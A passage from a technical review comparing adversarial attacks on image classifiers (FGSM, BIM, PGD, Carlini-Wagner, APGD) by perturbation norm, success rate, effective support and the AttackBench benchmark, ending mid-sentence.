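On CIFAR-10, both versions of BIM left the network with 0.57% accuracy, so the extra steps made the perturbations 4.5 times as large without causing more errors. FGSM's perturbations would look 5.7 times too large compared with the first version's, but only 1.3 times too large compared with the second's.

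Minimum-norm attacks are designed to end near the decision boundary, but BIM can produce perturbations of similar size if it is stopped early. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports mean L2 norms of 0.46 for early-stopped BIM and 0.35 for Carlini-Wagner on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. On SVHN, Carlini-Wagner's perturbations were larger, at 1.16 against 1.02 for early-stopped BIM.

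Stopping early makes the change smaller only if the attack starts with a small one, and Square Attack starts with stripes that use the full budget. A minimum-norm attack makes changes that are small only in the norm it minimises. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner, which changes a few pixels by large amounts, and its mean L2 norm on CIFAR-10 was 2.70, about the same as FGSM's.

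### How close minimum-norm attacks get to the minimum

If minimum-norm attacks all found the nearest misclassified input, their perturbations would be the same size. On ordinary models, the sizes are close. *PDPGD* (2021), which introduced a minimum-norm attack of that name, compared the average L2 norms of the perturbations from several attacks on MNIST networks.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on L2 attacks | Trained on L-infinity attacks |
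|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.13 | 3.08 | 5.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.01 | 2.34 | 2.08 |
| DDN | 1.00 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| FAB | 0.99 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| PDPGD | 0.98 | 2.18 | 1.06 |

On the ordinary network, all the attacks except DeepFool produce perturbations whose lengths agree to within about 3%. On the network trained on L-infinity attacks, Carlini-Wagner's perturbations are almost twice as long as PDPGD's, and DeepFool's are nearly five times as long. The network's decision boundary is the same for every attack, so the longer perturbations result from less effective searches.

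Even the best of a group of attacks can miss the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) found this minimum using Reluplex, a program that can prove facts about small networks. In many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller than the best perturbation from an iterative attack. The networks were tiny because the proofs take too long on larger ones, so the gap on a modern classifier could be quite different.

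### The same L1 budget with a cap on each value

An L1 budget lets an attack make a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian and colleagues measured how much L1 attacks depend on the large changes by capping the change to any single value, while keeping the total budget at 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 20 for ImageNet. An attack that uses its whole budget of 4 must change at least 32 values under a cap of 32/255, and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

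They tested three attacks: APGD-L1, a version of APGD built for L1 budgets; SLIDE, which changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step; and FMN-L1. Whenever a step left the allowed region, they projected the perturbation onto the nearest point that satisfied the budget, the cap and the pixel range together.

Suppose a step proposes changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the total budget is 0.6. The ordinary L1 projection subtracts 0.1 from each, giving 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If each change is also capped at 0.25, the joint projection gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, which uses the full budget. Trimming the ordinary result to the cap gives 0.25, 0.2 and 0, which leaves a quarter of the budget unused. This is why trimming did so badly in the comparison mentioned earlier. With a cap of 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 network, FMN-L1 succeeded on 92% of images when the cap applied throughout the search, but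 on only 4% when the finished perturbation was trimmed to the cap.

The main experiment covered three attacks on each of six ordinary models, for 18 settings in all. For each setting, Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. That cap was 32/255 or less in every setting. The medians given earlier (97% of success kept and an 80% fall in the largest single change) are for these caps.

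The 97% is partly a result of the selection rule, which excludes anything below 95%. The tightest caps that met the rule are more informative. Their median was 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. Requiring 99% of the original success instead raised the median to 32/255.

The uncapped success rate also counts only the images for which the attack found an adversarial perturbation, which may be fewer than the images that have one. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful perturbations. On another ImageNet model, keeping the highest-loss result from five runs instead of one halved a similar gap, from 4 percentage points to 2. Some of SLIDE's change in success may also come from the different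 projection its uncapped version uses.

### Effective support

To describe how widely an attack spreads its changes, Shirian and colleagues use effective support:

S(δ) = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

The denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If an attack changes k values by equal amounts, S is exactly k, and if one change is much larger than the others, S is close to 1. The three perturbations in the first table have effective supports of 3,072, 1,217 and 3,024. The third is far smaller than the first but almost as evenly spread, and their effective supports are close because the formula ignores overall size.

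Across the 18 settings, the chosen caps raised effective support by a median of 177%. The increase ranged from 31% for SLIDE on two CIFAR models to more than tenfold for APGD-L1 on a CIFAR-100 model.

A capped attack might look more spread out simply because it uses less of its L1 budget. Shirian and colleagues checked this by matching the realized norms:

1. Run the capped attack and keep the images on which it succeeds.
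2. Measure the realized L1 norm of each successful perturbation.
3. Rerun the uncapped attack on the same image, with that norm as its budget.
4. Compare the two perturbations for each image.

The L1 norms in a typical pair differed by less than one part in a million. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the capped attack's median first.

| Dataset and attack | Largest change, capped / uncapped | Effective support, capped / uncapped | Success of the matched uncapped attack |
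|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 0.063 / 0.306 | 90 / 37 | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.126 / 0.285 | 55 / 38 | 99.2% |
| ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 0.016 / 0.457 | 1,770 / 215 | 97.0% |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.031 / 0.154 | 981 / 502 | 99.8% |

The difference in spread remained in all four cases, so a smaller total change can't explain it. (The success rates apply only to images that the capped attack had already fooled, which makes them higher than they would be on a whole dataset.)

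Perturbations of the same size in one norm can differ in the others. If two perturbations have the same L1 norm, the formula for S implies that their L2 norms differ by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of their effective supports. On ImageNet, the APGD-L1 medians imply that the uncapped perturbation has about 2.9 times the L2 norm of the capped one, although their L1 norms are equal. Their largest single changes differ by a factor of 29.

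### Adversarially trained models

On models trained to resist attack, the cap sometimes weakens attacks much more. Shirian and colleagues applied the same 95% rule to four such models. On one trained against L1 attacks, APGD-L1 could still work with a cap of 32/255. On one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, APGD-L1 and SLIDE both needed a cap of 64/255, and their effective support rose by less than 5%.

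On two transformers trained against L-infinity attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD-L1 kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested. The training may be part of the reason. If it mostly protects against small changes to many values, an L1 attack needs large changes, which the cap forbids. But training can't be the whole reason, because SLIDE kept at least 95% of its success on the same ImageNet model with a cap of only 4/255.

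Some of these percentages are also based on few successful attacks. For example, APGD-L1 fooled the L1-trained model on only 8.65% of images before any cap and 8.35% after.

### Several optimisers in one region

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, fixed the allowed region and changed the optimiser. The region limits the average change per value to 4/255, which on CIFAR-10 means an L1 norm of about 48. It also caps the change to each value at around 12/255, though the exact cap varies by location. All attacks on a given image had the same caps, and they shared a starting point where the algorithms allowed it.

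Three of the attacks were existing methods adapted to this region: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, and PMA, which maximises the gap between the highest wrong-class probability and that of the correct class. The fourth, the researchers' own, measures how sensitive the correct class's logit is to each location in the original image before the search begins. It then rewards changes at locations of above-average sensitivity and penalises changes elsewhere, without altering which changes are allowed.

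The table averages results over three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Sizes are in brightness levels, and the fourth column shows the share of the total change that falls on the most sensitive tenth of the image.

| Attack | Average change | Largest change | Share on the most sensitive tenth | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 4.00 | 11.5 | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| APGD, DLR | 4.00 | 11.9 | 10.8% | 13.4% |
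| PMA | 4.00 | 10.8 | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Guided attack | 3.91 | 16.8 | 28.2% | 20.3% |

The three existing attacks use the whole budget and spread it almost evenly over the image, whichever loss they use. The guided attack uses slightly less and succeeds more often. Its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than the best of the other three across all ten models in the study, which covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

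On a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, guiding the attack with a map of where the model is sensitive raised its success rate from 10.2% to 19.6%. A randomly shuffled map raised it to 14.2%, so part of the gain came from making the changes uneven, regardless of where the model is sensitive.

The existing attacks were also a weak baseline for a budget of this kind. Shirian and Vadaei adapted APGD-L1, an attack designed to concentrate its changes, to the same region. It succeeded on 32.6% of images for one CIFAR-10 model, compared with 18.0% for the guided attack, and it also did better on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models they tried. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the allocation of changes matters than that the guided attack allocates them in the best way.

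### How visible the changes are

A common measure of image distortion, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends on the perturbation only through its L2 norm. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(d / ‖δ‖₂²)

in decibels, and a higher value means less distortion. The three perturbations in the first table have PSNRs of 30.1, 39.6 and 48.0, although their L-infinity norms are equal.

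*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that PGD's examples had a PSNR 2.1 to 4.0 decibels higher than FGSM's, and concluded that they were less perceptible. Those gaps correspond to FGSM perturbations 27% to 59% longer in L2. They are differences in size, and would disappear by definition if the L2 norms were equal. (The attacks in that study also targeted measures of image similarity instead of classifiers.)

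Perturbations with the same L2 norm can differ on other measures, such as SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) compared seven attacks at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and the attack it introduced came third on PSNR and fourth on SSIM. C-GNC was the least visible by both measures, probably because it smooths its perturbations, which removes fine-grained noise.

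The two studies of L1 budgets measured changes with LPIPS, the learned distance described earlier, and with other distances. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues' cap of 4/255 cut the median LPIPS of APGD-L1's perturbations by 68% and lowered its success from 89.4% to 85.5%. With a cap of 8/255, LPIPS fell by 38% for FMN-L1 and 26% for SLIDE. By contrast, the guided attack of Shirian and Vadaei concentrated its changes, and its average LPIPS on ImageNet was about 19% above that of APGD with cross-entropy, even though its L1 norm was slightly lower.

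Both results suggest that large local changes are easier to notice, but the relationship is weak. Across all the successful ImageNet perturbations that Shirian and colleagues measured, LPIPS had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the largest single change and 0.13 with effective support.

There is much less evidence from people. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, participants saw pairs of original and attacked images and judged whether the two were the same. The study tested seven kinds of attack at three bounds each, and LPIPS computed with the network AlexNet tracked people's answers best. But the study compared different kinds of change to an image, so it can't show whether people would notice FGSM more readily than PGD at the same L2 norm.

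Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how well they survive being photographed. When Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images made with a budget of 16 brightness levels, the process undid 12.5% of FGSM's successes and 40.4% of BIM's. They attribute the difference to BIM's subtler perturbations. The larger L2 norm of FGSM's actual perturbations may also contribute, since the experiment matched only the budget.

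### Which norm to match

Ozbulak and colleagues compared the speed of three attacks while holding the amount of change constant. The attacks were L-BFGS (Szegedy and colleagues' original method), iterative FGSM (also called BIM) and Carlini-Wagner. They put the gradient that each attack uses into the same simple loop, rather than running the full algorithms, and made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples with each on an ImageNet ResNet-50. They also tried the gradient of the target class's logit alone.

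In the first experiment, every method multiplied its gradient by the same constant. In the second, every method rescaled each step so that the absolute values of its changes added up to 5. The table gives the mean number of steps needed to reach the target class.

| Gradient | Attack that uses it | Steps, same multiplier | Steps, same total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | L-BFGS | 114 | 55 |
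| Sign of cross-entropy | Iterative FGSM | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit | none of the three | 134 | 80 |
| Logit margin | Carlini-Wagner | 126 | 95 |

The signed gradient went from fastest to slowest. Its apparent speed in the first experiment came from taking much bigger steps.

But the second experiment favours the raw gradient, because it matches the L1 norm of each step. If the loss is linear with gradient g, then at equal L1 norm a step along g raises the loss d/S(g) times as much as a step along the signs of g, where S(g) is the gradient's effective support. This ratio is never below 1. At equal L2 norm the ratio is the square root of that, so it is still at least 1. At equal L-infinity norm, no step raises the loss more than the signed one.

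The three-value classifier from the previous section, with weights (3, −1, 0.5), shows the reversal. Each step in the table has a norm of 0.1.

| Norm matched | Fall in score, signed step | Fall in score, raw step |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| L2 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Ozbulak and colleagues' ranking is therefore evidence about efficiency per unit of L1 change, and it doesn't show that signed steps are a poor choice under an L-infinity budget. The study also didn't match the sizes of the final perturbations. Because steps can partly cancel, a method that needs more of them can still produce a smaller total change. For instance, using the logit margin took more steps than using the target logit alone but produced a smaller final perturbation.

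Matching L2 norms therefore removes the PSNR gap between FGSM and PGD, and matching for size can also remove or reverse a difference in speed. Stopping BIM at its first error removes much of the size gap between BIM and Carlini-Wagner even before matching. Matching is less effective at removing differences in where the attacks change the image. With L1 norms equal to within a millionth, capped and uncapped APGD-L1 still differed eightfold in effective support on ImageNet, and the guided attack succeeded more often than the attacks it was compared with while using slightly less of the shared budget.

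## How much do success rates differ when the bound is the same?

Attacks that look very different may succeed about equally often, because two perturbations can point in different directions and both fool the classifier. On models trained to resist attack, a strong attack at the usual L-infinity budget lowers accuracy by about 8 to 10 percentage points more than a weak one. *CARD* (2026), which trains small networks to imitate a larger robust one, measures the same CIFAR-10 networks under four kinds of attack at 8/255. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent. IAD and AdaAD are earlier training methods of the same kind.

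| Attack | WideResNet-34-10 (the larger network) | ResNet-18, IAD | ResNet-18, AdaAD | ResNet-18, CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.75 | 82.84 | 84.28 | 84.06 |
| FGSM | 62.40 | 59.69 | 60.97 | 61.89 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.83 | 54.13 | 56.17 | 56.73 |
| Margin-loss attack, 20 steps | 55.49 | 51.72 | 53.36 | 54.50 |
| AutoAttack | 54.33 | 50.10 | 52.02 | 53.10 |

AutoAttack counts as successful on an image if any of its member attacks causes an error. On the WideResNet, it lowers accuracy by 30.4 points, compared with 26.9 for PGD and 22.4 for FGSM, which takes a single step and still achieves almost three quarters of AutoAttack's reduction. The margin-loss attack lowers accuracy by 2.2 to 2.8 points more than PGD across the four networks. Both use the same number and size of steps, so the difference probably comes from the loss.

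On ordinary networks, strong attacks succeed on nearly every image at the usual budgets, so their success rates differ only at much smaller budgets. Pintor and colleagues compared PGD with FMN on ImageNet networks at an L-infinity budget of 0.0004, a tenth of one brightness level. With a ResNet-18, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%. With a VGG-16, both succeeded on 49.0%. Under an L1 budget of 1, FMN's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on the ResNet-18 and 9.4 on the VGG-16.

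### Mostly the same images

Two attacks with similar success rates could still succeed on different images. Liu and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-34 trained on PGD examples by running PGD and C&W for 500 steps each at 8/255. Both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of CIFAR-10 test images, only PGD succeeded on another 1.84%, and only C&W on another 1.57%. Their C&W is the budget-limited version discussed earlier, whose exact form is uncertain.

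At least one attack succeeded on 58.12% of the images, and both succeeded on 94% of those. If the two attacks succeeded independently, that share would be 39%. Some images are much easier than others for both attacks.

Part of the agreement comes from images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Liu and colleagues appear to count these as successes, since their ImageNet results include "success rates" of 21% to 49% for no attack. They don't give the ResNet-34's error rate on unaltered images, but CARD's networks misclassify 15% to 17% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. If the ResNet-34 misclassifies 16% and both attacks count those images, excluding them would lower the shared fraction from 94% to 92%. PGD's success rate would fall more, from 56.55% of all images to 48.3% of those the network originally got right.

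The success rates of PGD and C&W differ by only 0.27 points, but the attacks disagree on 341 of the 10,000 test images. Only these images help to decide which attack is stronger, and they split 184 to 157. McNemar's test compares that split with coin tosses. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 16% of the time, so the test doesn't show that either attack is stronger. Two PGD runs from different random starts would probably disagree on a few images too, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many.

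*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) applies the same test to attacks that may change only a fixed number of pixels. It compares a new attack, GRS, with an ensemble called sAA in 18 combinations of model and budget. GRS was significantly stronger in eight and not significantly different in nine.

From PGD to APGD to SDM, each stronger attack succeeds on nearly all the images the weaker one does, plus some others, which is a different pattern from PGD and C&W. APGD succeeded on 0.73% of images where PGD failed, while PGD succeeded on fewer than 0.03% where APGD failed. SDM led APGD by 1.51 points, the same as the share of images on which SDM succeeded and APGD failed, so APGD succeeded where SDM failed on almost none.

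PGD and C&W fail on different images, so both are worth running. The ResNet-34's robust accuracy is 43.45% under PGD and 43.72% under C&W, but 41.88% if an image has to be classified correctly under both. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends reporting this last kind of figure, which averages the worst result for each image.

### When the higher loss fails

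One reason PGD misses images is that a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean an error, as in the invented example earlier. Liu and colleagues found a real case by comparing PGD with C&W. The two points in the table are perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255. The logit margin is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.

| | Higher-loss point | Lower-loss point |
|---|---|---|
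| Probability of the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the leading wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 49.51% | 7.81% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Logit margin | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Attack result | failure | success |

The correct class's probability is 4.5 percentage points lower at the higher-loss point, but the classifier spreads the remaining probability over nine wrong classes there, and none of them has a higher probability than the correct one. At the lower-loss point, one wrong class gets most of the remaining probability. The margin ranks the two points correctly.

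The cross-entropy loss on an attacked image determines whether the model misclassifies it only if the loss is below 0.69 or above ln K, where K is the number of classes. Below 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so no other class can beat it. Above ln K, the correct class has less than 1/K, so some other class must have more. This upper threshold is 2.30 for CIFAR-10, 4.61 for CIFAR-100 and 6.91 for ImageNet.

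The range is wider with more classes, but C&W's advantage over PGD stays about the same in these experiments. Averaged over four defences on a ResNet-34, C&W's L-infinity lead is 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on Mini-ImageNet, which also has 100 classes.

To see how common the problem is, Liu and colleagues collected the images on which PGD failed and C&W succeeded. There were 190 on a ResNet-18, 192 on a GoogLeNet and 202 on a VGG-19. PGD's final loss was about 0.1 higher than C&W's on average, even though PGD had failed. This is an average, so the pattern may not hold for every image. C&W may also have ended with a low loss because its objective doesn't reward raising the loss further once the model makes an error.

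SDM provides better evidence that the choice of loss matters, since it failed on only 16 to 20 of the images in each group. But it also changes the schedule, so the loss may not be the only reason it failed so rarely. A poor choice of loss in PGD also can't explain the 184 images on which PGD succeeded and C&W failed.

### Rankings that change with the norm and the budget

Liu and colleagues also compared the attacks under both norms on the same defended networks, with 500 steps for PGD and C&W. The table gives success rates in percent for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. The first row is ordinary adversarial training with PGD, and MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of that training.

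| Defence | PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | C&W, L-infinity 8/255 | PGD, L2 1.0 | C&W, L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.55 | 56.28 | 71.12 | 70.26 |
| MART | 48.47 | 53.70 | 60.42 | 48.60 |
| HAT | 46.91 | 50.63 | 57.38 | 45.77 |
| LOAT | 45.10 | 49.28 | 55.65 | 43.71 |

On the MART network, C&W's success rate is 5.2 percentage points higher than PGD's under the L-infinity bound and 11.8 points lower under the L2 bound. Across the study's 24 defended networks on three datasets, C&W does better than PGD on 23 under L-infinity and on none under L2. The largest L2 gap is on Mini-ImageNet, where PGD succeeds on 75.51% of images and C&W on 53.22%.

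If C&W's advantage in L-infinity comes from its loss, that loss should also help in L2, because the margin doesn't depend on the norm. Something else in the attack seems to go wrong in L2, and results at other budgets suggest a possible cause. The next table covers a ResNet-34 with ordinary adversarial training, again in percent.

| L2 budget | PGD, CIFAR-10 | C&W, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | C&W, CIFAR-100 |
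|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.51 | 37.94 | 60.78 | 63.18 |
| 1.0 | 71.12 | 70.26 | 81.83 | 79.71 |
| 1.5 | 92.24 | 89.11 | 93.97 | 86.91 |
| 2.0 | 98.70 | 94.27 | 98.27 | 88.89 |
| 2.5 | 99.87 | 94.73 | 99.56 | 89.03 |
| 3.0 | 99.99 | 94.74 | 99.92 | 89.03 |

C&W is ahead at the smallest budget, but it falls behind by the time the budget reaches 1.0 and then stops improving. At a budget of 3.0, it still fails on about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 11% of CIFAR-100 images. PGD succeeds on nearly all of them, so C&W is missing adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

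Carlini and colleagues give a simple test for such cases. Without a limit on the perturbation, any attack should eventually reach 100% success, and one that doesn't is being applied incorrectly. Even the L2 curve for this C&W attack, which stops at a finite budget, appears to fail that test.

Setting c too small for some images would produce this pattern, since a larger budget doesn't help when the norm penalty already limits the perturbation. In L-infinity, C&W reaches 99.25% on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, with no sign of a plateau. Liu and colleagues may therefore have used something closer to margin-loss PGD in L-infinity and to the original penalty method in L2.

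The paper's text describes an L2 step of fixed length along the gradient, but the printed formula uses the gradient's signs. With the paper's step size of 0.2, the formula would give a step of length 11 on CIFAR-10 before projection, eleven times the budget. The mismatch may be only a misprint.

The ranking can also change within L-infinity. With 100 steps at a bound of 8/255, C&W's success rate is 1.3 to 3.7 points lower than PGD's on five of six ImageNet models.

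The strongest attack also depends on the budget. In Liu and colleagues' figures, APGD beats SDM in 12 of the 24 combinations of dataset, norm and budget, although they write that SDM does best at every budget they tried. SDM leads by up to about 3 points at the smaller budgets, and APGD leads by a fraction of a point at the larger ones, where every working attack has a success rate close to 100%.

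### Steps and tuning

Attacks held to the same norm bound can still use different amounts of computation. On the adversarially trained ResNet-34, SDM with 10 steps succeeded on 56.87% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than PGD with 500 steps. Running SDM for 500 steps raised its success rate by less than two points, to 58.79%.

SDM's results also depend on its settings. Ten steps gave 55.10% when split into two stages of five, and 56.87% when split into five stages of two. Liu and colleagues chose between such splits using some of the same networks and datasets they then used to compare the attacks, but they kept PGD's step size at 2/255 throughout. Some of SDM's advantage may therefore come from tuning.

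The comparison particularly disadvantages APGD at low step counts. When the total is 100 steps or fewer, Liu and colleagues split APGD's steps among five restarts. With a total of 20 steps, each run gets only four, which is too few for an attack designed to explore early and refine later.

Pintor and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by running five minimum-norm attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with 1,000 queries per run. They compared the attacks by median L2 perturbation norm, the budget at which an attack succeeds on half the images. When each attack used the same settings for every image, the medians ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. When the researchers ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result, the range narrowed to 0.61 to 0.67. Most of the apparent difference between the algorithms therefore came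 from how well a single configuration suited every image.

Tuning doesn't always remove the difference between attacks. On an MNIST model trained on L-infinity attacks, Carlini-Wagner's median perturbation size was 4.22 even when tuned for each image, compared with 1.23 for FMN. Carlini-Wagner took 799 queries to get within 10% of its final result, and FMN took 94. Pintor and colleagues allowed 250 steps for each value of c, so 1,000 queries are enough to try only four values.

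### AttackBench

*AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, is the largest comparison of attacks under the same limit on computation. It covers 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. The researchers ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models.

The CIFAR-10 models are an undefended WideResNet, a model with a certified defence (a defence with a mathematical guarantee), two adversarially trained models, and one whose defence makes gradients hard to use. The ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models. Cinà and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images.

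The limit of 2,000 passes applies to each image. A forward pass (which computes the output) and a backward pass (which computes the gradient) each count as one, so an ordinary gradient attack gets about 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient so that the search can't make further progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation so far, in case the attack returns a worse one.

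Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need a perturbation budget, ε, set in advance. The benchmark first runs them at ε = 1/255 for L-infinity or ε = 1 for L2, then doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one ε that fails and one that succeeds, it narrows the interval by binary search. It does ten runs in all, so each gets about a tenth of the passes, or around 100 steps.

The benchmark then scores each attack by its whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Write ρ₀ for the model's accuracy without an attack, and ρₐ(ε) for its accuracy when attack a has budget ε. The area under the curve is

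Aₐ = ∫₀^ε₀ ρₐ(ε) dε

and a stronger attack gives a smaller area. For comparison, Cinà and colleagues build an ideal attack, a*, by taking the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. They set ε₀ to the smallest budget at which a* succeeds on every image. The attack's optimality on that model is

ξₐ = (ρ₀ε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A_a*)

An attack scores 100% if it always matches the best known perturbation and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀. The overall score is the average over models.

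Suppose a model correctly classifies three images, and the smallest known successful perturbations have norms of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The budget ε₀ is then 1.0. The ideal attack succeeds with 0.8, 0.6 and 0 to spare, for a total of 1.4. Suppose another attack finds perturbations of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5. It fails on the third image, where its perturbation exceeds the budget, and has 0.7 and 0.5 to spare on the other two, for a total of 1.2. Its optimality is 1.2/1.4, or 86%.

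One unusually robust image can greatly change this score. Adding a fourth image with a smallest known perturbation of 10 would raise ε₀ to 10, and the same attack would score 97.5% even if it failed on that image. Two attacks with scores in the high nineties may therefore differ noticeably at a budget such as 8/255.

The table gives the five best and five worst scores on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues group implementations that perform alike, and name the library when only some versions of an attack did badly. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and FGM is the L2 version of FGSM. BB is the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

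| Place | L2 attack | Optimality | L-infinity attack | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN | 92.9% | Targeted APGD | 97.6% |
| 2 | APGD | 92.9% | APGD | 97.5% |
| 3 | Targeted APGD | 92.2% | BIM (Foolbox) | 94.6% |
| 4 | PDGD | 91.7% | PGD (AdvLib) | 93.2% |
| 5 | FMN | 90.8% | PDPGD | 90.8% |
| Fifth from last | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 40.6% | APGD (ART) | 77.5% |
| Fourth from last | FGM | 37.9% | FGSM | 62.9% |
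| Third from last | DeepFool (ART) | 32.3% | Carlini-Wagner (ART) | 62.5% |
| Second from last | BB (Foolbox) | 30.9% | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 46.8% |
| Last | BIM (ART) | 22.6% | BB (Foolbox) | 32.0% |

DDN also came first in L2 on ImageNet, and targeted APGD came first in L-infinity with 99.2%. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but with a search over budgets it matches or beats attacks designed to find small perturbations.

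Some attacks stop well below the limit of 2,000 passes. FGSM used about 60 passes per image, including the search over budgets, and Foolbox's DeepFool used about 500 in L2. Their low scores partly reflect designs that favour speed. Running time can also differ between attacks that use the same number of passes. In L2, DDN and APGD have the same score, but DDN reportedly took 278 seconds and APGD took 709.

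The ceiling severely limits the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps for each value of c, while the benchmark had to fit the entire search over c into about 1,000 steps. With nine values of c, that leaves about 110 steps each. The ceiling limits the L-infinity version even more, because that version also has to lower its threshold round by round.

AdvLib's L2 Carlini-Wagner nearly matches DDN on the undefended network, at 96.0% against 98.0%, but falls well behind on the certified model, at 58.2% against 88.7% for the best version of DDN. On one adversarially trained model, AdvLib's L-infinity version eventually caused an error on every image but scored only 0.6%, because nearly all its perturbations were larger than ε₀. These Carlini-Wagner runs used little computation, and longer runs could do much better.

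### One algorithm, several libraries

The top five L2 attacks in AttackBench are about two points apart, but versions of a single attack in different libraries can differ by more than 50 points. The next table compares high- and low-scoring versions under the same norm and limit on passes. Some rows average scores that Cinà and colleagues list for individual models.

| Attack | Norm and dataset | Higher score | Lower score |
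|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 25.6% (ART) |
| APGD | L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART) |
| APGD | L2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) |
| APGD | L-infinity, ImageNet | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) |
| BIM | L2, CIFAR-10 | 88.3% (Foolbox) | 22.6% (ART) |
| PGD | L2, CIFAR-10 | 83.0% (TorchAttacks) | 54.7% (AdvLib) |
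| Carlini-Wagner | L2, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% (AdvLib) | 64.8% (TorchAttacks) |

No library has the best implementation of every attack. AdvLib has the best implementation of Carlini-Wagner in L2 and the worst of PGD, while the reverse is true for TorchAttacks.

Cinà and colleagues attribute the L1 gap for APGD to ART's extra random starts. On one adversarially trained model, the original code scores 97% and ART's version 3%. The difference might be much smaller if both versions were tested at one fixed budget, because the test wouldn't involve a search for smaller budgets.

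The ImageNet gaps for APGD are 59.7 points in L2 and 57.9 in L-infinity. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code maximises cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib's version maximises the DLR loss, but they don't report a run with the losses swapped. Two results give reason to doubt that the loss fully explains the gaps. On CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, the original code scores slightly higher than AdvLib, at 97.5% against 96.2%, and Liu and colleagues found that PGD with cross-entropy did better than C&W on most of their ImageNet models. A fault in how the original code ran on ImageNet could have contributed.

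Some implementations barely run the attack. On CIFAR-10, with images in batches of 128, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, which appears to be the model's ordinary error rate. When Cinà and colleagues processed images one at a time, the same library's APGD was among the best, with an optimality of about 98.5%. A paper that tested a defence using this code with large batches could have reported that the defence was nearly perfect.

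The score for that failed run also doesn't match the benchmark's formula. An attack that never succeeds should have an optimality of zero, but Cinà and colleagues list 66.0% for this one in L-infinity. FGSM scores lower on the same model, at 56.2%, although it eventually causes errors on 99.8% of images. The low end of the ranking therefore needs checking against success rates. The leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so their scores are less likely to have this problem.

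### What else to match

AttackBench measures what attacks achieve with limited computation, whereas Carlini and colleagues, who were concerned with testing defences, advise running each attack until more steps stop helping. They argue that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The best attack for a quick test can still lose to a slower one that runs to convergence, so a fair comparison should give results both with limited computation and at convergence.

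Together, the two works and the later experiments suggest matching or reporting the following in addition to the norm and budget:

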